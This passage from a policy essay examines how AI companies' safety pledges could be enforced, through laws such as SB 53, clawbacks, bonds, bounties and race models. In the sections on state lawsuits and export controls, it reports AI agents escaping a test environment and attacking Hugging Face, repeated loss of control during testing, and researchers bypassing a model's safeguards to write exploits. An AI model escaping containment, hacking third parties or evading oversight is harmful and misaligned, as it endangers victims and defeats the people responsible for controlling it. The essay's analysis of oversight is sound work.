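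The escape clause resembles the bad-market excuse in Ohio's subsidy contracts, but no published index shows how close a rival is to a better model, so a developer would have to guess. The clause protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also gives every company an excuse that is hard to disprove.

### How well companies have kept their pledges

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in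 July 2024. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers gave credit only for published evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had not promised to publish any. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some of the signatories mostly don't build models. The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed what companies did, because some would have tested their models anyway, just as many subsidized firms would have hired without the subsidy. The study does show that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so the public can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that acted but didn't publish evidence.

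More precise pledges are easier to check. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI pledged in a published policy not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. No state law yet required xAI to follow its own policy, so the breach had no legal consequence.

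Google promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new model for seven days without a safety report, which is plausible but unconfirmed. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that collects such cases, so her examples don't show how often companies keep their word.

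### Changing a pledge instead of breaking it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the strictest if-then commitments of any leading developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to apply certain safeguards when a model reached a given capability, or pause development until it could. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause.

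Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

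Anthropic replaced its promise, so there was no breach to penalize. Companies in Texas did something similar when they renegotiated their jobs targets, but they needed the state to agree, and Lockheed Martin had to accept a smaller grant. Anthropic needed no outside agreement and had no grant to lose. The main consequence was damage to its reputation.

Companies can easily revise their pledges, which limits how well any penalty for breaking them can deter. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $100 million, breaking the pledge would certainly bring a $1 billion penalty, and rewriting the pledge first would cost $5 million in lost goodwill. The company would rewrite the pledge because that is the least expensive option. Raising the penalty to $10 billion would make no difference, because rewriting the pledge avoids the penalty altogether.

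There are good reasons to let companies revise their pledges. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and a company shouldn't have to keep using a bad test. But a company can also use that freedom to drop a good safeguard just before it becomes expensive. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind of change a company has made, particularly if it changes the policy before its tests show that a model has crossed the pledge's threshold.

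The newest pledge is even looser. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord is not binding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so a company that ignored it would risk angering the president but would face no penalty under the accord. "Robust" is vague enough that a company could probably claim to have complied.

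### Laws that give a pledge legal force

California was the first state to make AI companies follow their own safety policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They may not mislead the public about whether they follow the framework, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

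Companies still write their own rules under SB 53. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project. A company can also change its rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An AI company can therefore explain a change after making it, whereas a Texas company at least had to get its new target approved before the deadline.

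Anthropic had supported SB 53, but it didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its legal document but not in a voluntary one, so SB 53 gives it a reason to keep the legal document short. Doing so isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since any company's lawyers would probably advise it.

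New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have pledged to. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission considers promises made under the code when it sets a fine, but the fine is for breaking the Act, so a company owes nothing for abandoning a voluntary pledge that goes further than the Act requires.

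### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was a coding model and the first of OpenAI's models that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating called for extra safeguards against a model that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

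OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently over long periods. Its tests and its own experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on tests it believed were reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

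The dispute resembles the one over whether Owens-Brockway had closed its plant when most of the equipment was still there. In both cases, a company that had not met a condition under its obvious meaning relied on a narrower one. OpenAI's position seems weaker because it wrote the condition on its own and didn't publish its interpretation until it released the model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a safety framework.

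Unlike the Owens-Brockway dispute, which the Michigan court settled, this one has no public resolution. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and by mid-November 2026 it had announced no decision on the complaint.

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, a new document for SB 53, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation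 of its approach. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

This complaint should be easier to resolve, because anyone can check whether a report contains a risk tier. But the penalty would be for leaving out the tiers, which is weak evidence about whether the models were safe. If a court found three violations, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

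### How large the penalties are

The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of a company that earns $47 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $47 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 11 minutes, then 34 minutes |
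| AI Act, European Union | 3 percent of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Gallagher wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue run rate was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a recent period, often by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, and this figure was unaudited.

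Fast growth also weakens the European penalty, because the Commission caps the fine based on the previous year's turnover. If a company had $10 billion in revenue last year and now has an annual run rate of $47 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, or a little over two days of its current revenue.

An AI company's breach gain is mostly the safeguard costs and delays it avoids. OpenAI said the stronger controls it adopted after its models hacked another company in July had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Suppose a safeguard delays a new model by a week, costing a company with a $47 billion annual run rate only 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $9 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company from skipping the safeguard, even if California always caught it.

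The maximum European fine is a more serious threat. Three percent of $47 billion is $1.41 billion, so with a 50 percent chance of collection the expected cost is $705 million. That would outweigh more than a year of delays at the same weekly cost, but only about three weeks if falling behind competitors cost the company a quarter of its revenue. The Commission could also impose less than the maximum.

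An official finding that a company had broken its safety rules could do more damage than the fine, since business customers and regulators elsewhere would notice. The Texas subsidy study suggests that companies do care about this kind of publicity, but publicity can't deter much if the attorney general's office doesn't say whether it is investigating.

### Penalties for misleading the public

A broken pledge can also be illegal if it misled people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices, which a company may violate if it tells customers it monitors its models constantly when it doesn't. Openly announcing a weaker policy probably isn't deceptive, so this law is also more lenient toward revising a pledge than secretly breaking it.

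The FTC has limited power to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the provision the agency had long used to make companies return their gains allowed it only to seek an injunction. The FTC can still seek money for consumers, but the process is slower. It usually has to win a case before the agency itself, then show a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally can't fine a company that hasn't broken an existing rule or order. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, but the investigations may not lead to penalties.

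States have broader powers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which AI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

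The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who relied on a misleading statement, the maximum would be $250 million, or 250 times the limit for one violation of SB 53.

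California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state is suing over, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This remedy, called disgorgement, suits a broken pledge better than a fixed fine. But the models in the Hugging Face attack were still experimental, so the state may struggle to show how much OpenAI profited from poor monitoring. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

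Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. The state is asking for damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It has also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would probably cost OpenAI far more than the fines in SB 53.

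### A permission the government can withdraw

The closest thing to a clawback for an AI company so far is a letter from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to share its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's account of the dispute, says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

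The department acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Almost 20 days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to its most advanced models before release, share information about ways around its safeguards, and report malicious activity.

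In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore lose permission to sell its models freely, whereas most AI pledges come with no benefit to lose. Anthropic also can't rewrite these commitments by itself, as it did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The threat could be large. A company with a run rate of $47 billion takes in about $2.6 billion in 20 days. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, another 20-day shutdown would cost about $260 million, far more than the maximum fine in California or New York.

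But the letter doesn't define a failure, and the phrase "should circumstances change" lets the department bring the controls back even if Anthropic has kept every promise. As with the teachers' grants, mistaken penalties weaken the incentive to comply. If the chance of new controls is 70 percent when Anthropic breaks its commitments and 20 percent when it keeps them, only the 50-point difference gives it a reason to keep them.

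A shutdown also hurts customers, who had no notice of or say in the first one. Five senators complained that the government's unpredictable approach encouraged buyers to switch to Chinese models. Officials may therefore hesitate to carry out the threat, just as they hesitate to bill a local employer. The letter applies only to Anthropic, so a rival that never made these commitments can't lose anything by ignoring them.

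The letter resembles a recision more than a clawback, because it affects only future sales. If Anthropic broke its commitments after a year, the department could stop it from sharing the models with foreigners, but the letter would give the government no claim on the money Anthropic had already earned from the models.

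## What could be taken back from an AI company that broke its pledge?

Most AI safety pledges come with no payment to take back. To use a clawback, someone would first have to attach the pledge to a new benefit or persuade the company to put up something of its own that it could lose.

The pledge would also have to be firm enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had promised to stop development if their safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50 percent, and the other eight 25 percent or less. xAI had said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were serious enough. A company that has promised only that it may stop can continue without breaking its pledge, however much it has at stake.

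### A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, proposed a tax credit for AI companies' research on safety and security. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would credit a company 25 percent of what it spends on eligible research, such as protecting models from attack. The company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings apart from sensitive details, and maintain a public responsible scaling policy, the kind of document that contains companies' if-then commitments. The credit would expire after ten years.

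ARI's proposal has no repayment clause. It requires a company to have a policy but doesn't require the company to follow it, so a company could break its policy and still claim the credit. The example below adds a clawback, under which the company must repay the credit if it releases a model without the safeguards its policy requires.

Suppose a company receives a $200 million credit for $800 million of eligible research. A year later, it releases a model before the promised safeguards are ready and gains $2 billion by reaching customers ahead of its rivals. The government has a 60 percent chance of detecting the breach, acting on it and collecting. With a year's interest at 8 percent, the company owes $216 million, so its expected cost is about $130 million. To deter the breach, the repayment would have to be about $3.3 billion under the formula for sizing a clawback, which divides the $2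 billion gain by 0.6. Better enforcement wouldn't help much, because the company would still be almost $1.8 billion ahead if the government were certain to collect.

A clawback of the credit alone would therefore deter only breaches worth less than $130 million, such as skipping a test that would delay a release by a few days. A surcharge could close the gap, but it would have to be about $3.1 billion, more than 15 times the credit. Claiming a tax credit is optional, and a company that saw a 6 percent chance of having to pay $3.3 billion despite its best efforts would probably turn it down, because its expected loss would be as large as the credit.

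The government could instead take back every credit the company had ever received. A company that claimed $200 million a year would owe about $1.3 billion with interest after five years and $3.1 billion after ten. The expected cost after ten years would be almost $1.9 billion, nearly enough to deter the breach. But by then ARI's credit would have expired, and the company would probably have more to gain from an early release.

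### Contracts, computing power and legal protection

Customers and suppliers could also make keeping the pledge a condition of something the company needs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could supervise AI developers, suggests that funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power.

Losing a contract costs a company only the profit on it. If a government cancelled a contract worth $1 billion a year on which the company made a 20 percent profit, the company would lose $200 million a year, and its losses would take 16.5 years to reach $3.3 billion.

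Cutting off computing power is a much stronger threat, because a company can't train or run its models without it. A company with an annual revenue run rate of $47 billion takes in about $3.6 billion in four weeks, so a cloud provider that cut it off for a month could do enough damage to deter the breach in the example. But the provider would lose a large customer, and everyone who relied on the company's models would suffer too. For the same reasons, officials might hesitate to repeat the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

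Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips that could make the cut-off automatic. A second processor in the same tamper-proof case would check what the chip was doing and could refuse to run large computations without a current licence. It could also block the chip if the owner didn't install a software update every few months. Petrie and colleagues designed this mainly for agreements between states, and engineers still have to solve several technical problems to make it secure. The cut-off would stop a company from using its chips in future but wouldn't recover anything it had already earned with them, so it is closer to a recision than a clawback.

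A legislature could offer legal protection instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules that can reduce or waive penalties for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits, report them promptly and fix them. The rules exclude bad faith and some serious cases, so a company that knowingly broke its pledge could lose the protection.

This protection is worth only as much as the penalties it removes, so immunity from a $1 million fine is worth at most $1 million. Immunity from a 5 percent chance of paying $10 billion in damages would be worth about $500 million, but losing it would hurt the company only if its breach led to a lawsuit. A company that released a model early would keep the whole gain if nothing went wrong, and if the model caused a disaster, the company might go bankrupt before the victims could collect.

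### A bond

A bond leaves something to take even if the company received no benefit, because the company pledges its own money. The most detailed discussion of this, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), is about countries. The paper considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to attack them. One option is to give valuable assets to an independent third party, which would keep them if the country broke its promise. The paper calls this speculative, and two of the difficulties it raises would also apply to a company.

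One problem with a bond is deciding when to return it. A country or company could wait until it had its assets back and then break its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests putting up something the owner can keep using while it is at risk, such as AI chips in another jurisdiction that the owner operates remotely. A company could put some of its chips in a data centre run by a trustee, which would confiscate them after a breach. The company could then leave the chips there as a bond indefinitely while still using them.

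The other difficulty is that a sum that seems large now could be trivial to a country that has grown rich from powerful AI. For a company that takes in $47 billion a year, a $3.3 billion bond equals 26 days' revenue, or 13 days' if revenue doubled. A bond set as a percentage of revenue would keep up with that growth better than a fixed sum.

Bonds are also expensive for companies that keep their promises. Suppose the trustee holds the $3.3 billion in safe investments that earn 4 percent, while the company's investors expect 12 percent. The difference costs the company about $267 million a year. A large developer could afford this, but a start-up probably couldn't. *foom liability*, a blog post about requiring AI developers to carry insurance against disasters, warns that a very large requirement would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on human-level AI. It leaves open whether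 these organisations would be more responsible on average, citing Elon Musk as a reason for doubt.

### Executives and staff

A much smaller penalty might work if it fell on the person who decides when to release the model. Suppose that person is the chief executive, who owns 1 percent of the company. An early release worth $2 billion to the company is worth $20 million to her. With the same 60 percent chance of collection, the risk of losing just over $33 million of her shares would outweigh her gain, and that is about a hundredth of what the company would have to stake.

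This design has no known proponent. American rules already make listed companies recover bonuses after accounting errors, but the rules don't cover safety pledges. The contract would have to stop the company from reimbursing the executive, since it could repay her $33 million to gain $2 billion. She might also find another way to release the model, such as weakening the tests that decide whether the safeguards are necessary. Clawbacks have similarly led executives to cut research instead of inflating their accounts.

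Other employees also have a financial reason to oppose a pledge, because AI companies pay many of them partly in shares. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion. If a long pause in development cut the company's value by 10 percent, she would lose $200,000. If the company instead broke its pledge and paid a $3.3 billion penalty, she would lose only about $13,000.

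If enough employees felt this way, they could threaten to leave for a rival. Managers who expected this might avoid declaring a pause, or might interpret test results so that no pause was required. If the employees did leave, the rival would gain experienced researchers, so the pause could speed up development elsewhere.

A company could reduce the problem by buying back some of its employees' shares and paying them more in cash, which keeps its value during a pause. It could also warn them well in advance, offer paid leave, or assign each of them a safety project to join if a pause began. Moving much of a company to new work within days is difficult, but software companies reorganise often, and the people who keep the servers running could mostly continue their usual work.

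The engineer's example also shows that it is much harder to deter a company from breaking a promise to pause than from breaking a promise to delay one release. If pausing would cost shareholders 10 percent of $500 billion, breaking the promise is worth $50 billion to them, and the penalty would have to be about $83 billion. Of the stakes described so far, only a long loss of computing power comes close.

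### A tax on the model's revenue

A legislature could also tax the revenue from any model that a company released in breach of its pledge. Like recapture taxes on farmland, the tax would not be retroactive if the legislature passed it before the release. No one is known to have proposed this tax either, though it resembles the disgorgement that California wants from OpenAI.

If the model in the example brings in $500 million in revenue a week and the company releases it eight weeks early, the company takes in $4 billion during those weeks, half of which is extra profit. The tax would have to take 83 percent of the revenue from those eight weeks, or about 26 percent of the revenue from the model's first 26 weeks, to reach $3.3 billion.

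Taxing revenue is easier than taking the profit from a breach, because the tax authority doesn't need to work out how much the company would have earned if it had waited. But many customers pay a single subscription for several models, so the company could attribute most of its sales to the models that weren't part of the breach. The tax would also do nothing about dangerous models that the company used internally and never sold, like the experimental ones in the attack on Hugging Face.

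The table compares the six stakes.

| Stake | Who provides it | What triggers the loss | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The government | A release without the promised safeguards | ARI proposed the credit, but not the clawback |
| Contracts and computing power | Customers, cloud providers or governments | Refusing supervision or breaking the pledge | *Who Can Say No?*, with supervision as the condition for getting them |
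| Legal protection | The legislature | Hiding a violation or acting in bad faith | *Frontier AI Auditing*, without tying it to a pledge |
| Bond | The company | A breach confirmed by a third party | *Demonstrating Restraint*, for countries |
| Executives' shares | The executives | A breach that they approved | No known proponent |
| Revenue tax | The company, after the breach | Selling a model released in breach | No known proponent |

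### When companies can choose whether to promise

A company can avoid any of these penalties by never making a pledge. Even so, a mathematical model of an AI race suggests that voluntary pledges could work better than punishing every company that takes risks. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) imagine two companies racing to finish an AI system. In each round, a company can be safe, which costs c and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a faster speed s.

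The companies share a small benefit, b, in every round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish the W rounds of work wins a large prize, B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe company has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The table gives a company's average payoff per round. The last column uses the researchers' main values of b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000 and d = 0.6.

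| Company | Rival | Payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − d)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 61 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − d)(sB/2W + b/2) | 31 |

Each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But each gets 31 if both are unsafe and 51 if both are safe. With these numbers, this conflict between individual and shared interests arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, companies learn to be safe without any penalty. Below it, they earn more in total by taking the risk.

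In a model by Han and colleagues, two companies can each promise to be safe before their race starts. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a company that breaks it loses speed. Han and colleagues simulated 100 companies that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy was to promise, keep the promise if the rival also promised, and punish a rival that cheated. Companies using this strategy were unsafe towards rivals that refused to promise.

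The table shows why this works. A company that refuses to promise faces an unsafe rival and gets 31. If both promise and keep their word, each gets 51, minus a small deduction for making the commitment. If a company promises and cheats, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The model's penalty therefore takes away the advantage gained by cheating, much as disgorgement does, and doesn't depend on any earlier benefit.

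To work well, punishment has to slow the company that imposes it only a little. In one version, a safe company lost 0.3 of its speed by punishing a cheat, which left it ahead of the cheat. In another, it lost its full speed of 1 and came to a standstill, and some cheats survived. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the punishment, although a smaller penalty of 0.5 was less effective at deterring unsafe behaviour.

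Making the promise voluntary also protects companies when the risk is low, because a company that never promised to be safe can take risks without a penalty. When companies could punish any unsafe rival at little expense, they often became safe even where taking risks would have benefited both companies.

In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, so when they describe unsafe development as collectively better, they are counting only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster could kill people outside the race, the range in which companies should be free to take risks would be much smaller. In the model, every breach is also noticed, and no company can rewrite its promise halfway through.

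The version with promises covers only two companies. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more, but they leave promises among larger groups to future work. The number of companies could matter because a third company that refuses to promise can undermine an agreement between the other two. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing developers get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule that binds them all. If only one of them holds back, risk falls by much less than it would under that rule.

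### Paying people to report a breach

Han's model assumes that a cheat is always caught. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a way to make detection more likely for ordinary crimes. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, he proposes that everyone carry insurance against legal penalties, that courts punish almost every crime with a fine, and that anyone who proves a crime in court receive a bounty. The insurer pays the fine, so it has a reason to monitor its clients and charge risky ones more. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* calls this a fine-insured bounty system. Under the multiplier principle, the system sets the fine at the harm done divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.

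*fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies fine-insured bounties to AI. In its example, Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever turned them in. A researcher with many colleagues is at risk because any of them could report the whole team and collect $1,000 for each member. Insurers would charge more to people who had bought a lot of AI chips, just as they charge more to drivers who run red lights. The post calls this a "hare-brained scheme" but suggests that the fine could be much higher.

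The Arkansas fine would punish all work on advanced AI, whether or not anyone had promised to stop, so it isn't a clawback. The bounty could still help enforce a pledge. Suppose 50 employees know that their company has released a model in breach, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 64 percent. If a bounty raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 92 percent. If every report led to payment, the penalty needed to outweigh a $2 billion gain would fall from about $3.1 billion to $2.2 billion.

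A company might try to pay witnesses to keep quiet. If the bounty were 1 percent of a $3.3 billion penalty, the company would have to offer more than $33 million to each of the 50 employees who knew. That would come to about $1.7 billion in total and use up most of its gain, so it would be cheaper to let only five people know in the first place.

Large bounties can also encourage the offences they are meant to expose. Hanson warns that if the fine and the bounty are very different, either the bounty hunters or the government may profit from causing more crimes. An engineer who stood to earn $33 million could disable a safeguard and then report that it was missing. Insurance could also weaken deterrence, though few insurers could pay $3.3 billion. If a company's premium stayed the same however it behaved, it would have little reason to keep its promise.

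### Pledges that depend on rivals

In Han's model, a company's promise lapses if its rival won't make the same one. Anthropic's revised policy has a similar condition. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI safety policies, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic can easily apply this condition, but it is nearly impossible for anyone else to enforce because it depends on what the company believes.

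There are good reasons to let a penalty depend on whether rivals keep their pledges. Suppose keeping the pledge costs a company $2 billion if its rivals keep theirs, but $5 billion if a rival breaks its pledge and takes the company's customers. A penalty that applied in both situations would have to be about $8.3 billion to keep the company to its word. If the penalty no longer applied after a rival's breach, $3.3 billion would be enough, and more companies would probably sign.

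People also react strongly to what their competitors do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but unsafe moves increased the risk of losing the winnings. The researchers expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In the full statistical models, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just made one.

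Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings come from an exploratory analysis done after the original hypotheses had failed, and the participants were playing for themselves rather than running a company. Still, the findings suggest that one visible breach could lead others to break their pledges even if the penalty stayed the same.

A penalty that depends on rivals needs rules for when it starts and ends. It could start once a minimum number of competitors have put up similar stakes, so no company has to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar threshold for individual researchers. Each would promise to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if at least N employees at every leading developer made the same promise. Until the threshold was met, a website would keep their names secret but publish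 how many had signed at each company, without identifying the companies. The researchers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor.

An independent auditor would have to decide when a rival had broken its pledge, because every company would benefit from accusing its competitors. The auditor could then suspend the other companies' penalty only for skipping the same safeguard. If a rival released a model without testing whether it could help make weapons, the others shouldn't be free to leave their model weights unprotected. The suspension should also come quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a side that secretly prepares to evade an agreement can build up a lead while the other side is still removing its own restrictions.

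The penalty should switch back on by default once the rival complies again. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. With such a rule, the penalty would apply if officials did nothing, whereas under most subsidy contracts their inaction lets the company off. However, a false report could trigger a penalty that nobody can stop in time.

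Some proposals would start a restriction, rather than end one, when a rival reports bad news. Alaga and Schuett suggest in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every participating developer should stop working on similar models. A shared auditor could run the tests, notify the other developers and decide when work could resume. The pause would stop competitors from overtaking the company that reported the danger. But if each developer could choose its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

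Alaga and Schuett also consider a contract between the developers, with penalties for any that refused to pause. They note that courts in many countries can't easily force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. A pause might cost it billions of dollars, so a small penalty might be worth paying.

### Leaving the pledge

A company that can leave its pledge at any time can avoid the penalty by leaving the day before it releases a model. The company in the example would do so if it had a $3.3 billion bond that the trustee returned on request. A notice period prevents this if the safeguards and the penalty both apply until the period ends.

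Suppose the $2 billion gain exists only because the company is three months ahead of its rivals. If it has to give a month's notice, it can still release the model two months before them. With six months' notice, its lead will be gone before it can release the model. The notice also gives competitors time to prepare and governments time to intervene.

It is hard to know how long the notice should be, but a model of a pause between two countries suggests how the answer could change. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the weaker country starts six months behind and, at the beginning of the pause, would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding computing power, so by month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. If it had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months.

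Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario about secret violations, so they can't determine the notice period for a company that leaves openly. But the trend probably applies to companies too. If companies keep buying chips while they hold back their models, a company that leaves later can move faster. Its rivals will have less time to respond once it starts, so they need more warning. A notice period that is long enough in the first year could therefore be too short in the third.

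Long notice periods would be dangerous for a company whose rival has broken its pledge, so the contract needs two ways out. A company that just wants to leave should give the full notice. If an auditor confirms that a rival has broken its pledge, the others should be able to suspend the matching safeguard within days. The contract could also let a company switch to a better safeguard without notice if an independent reviewer approves, because some tests will become outdated.

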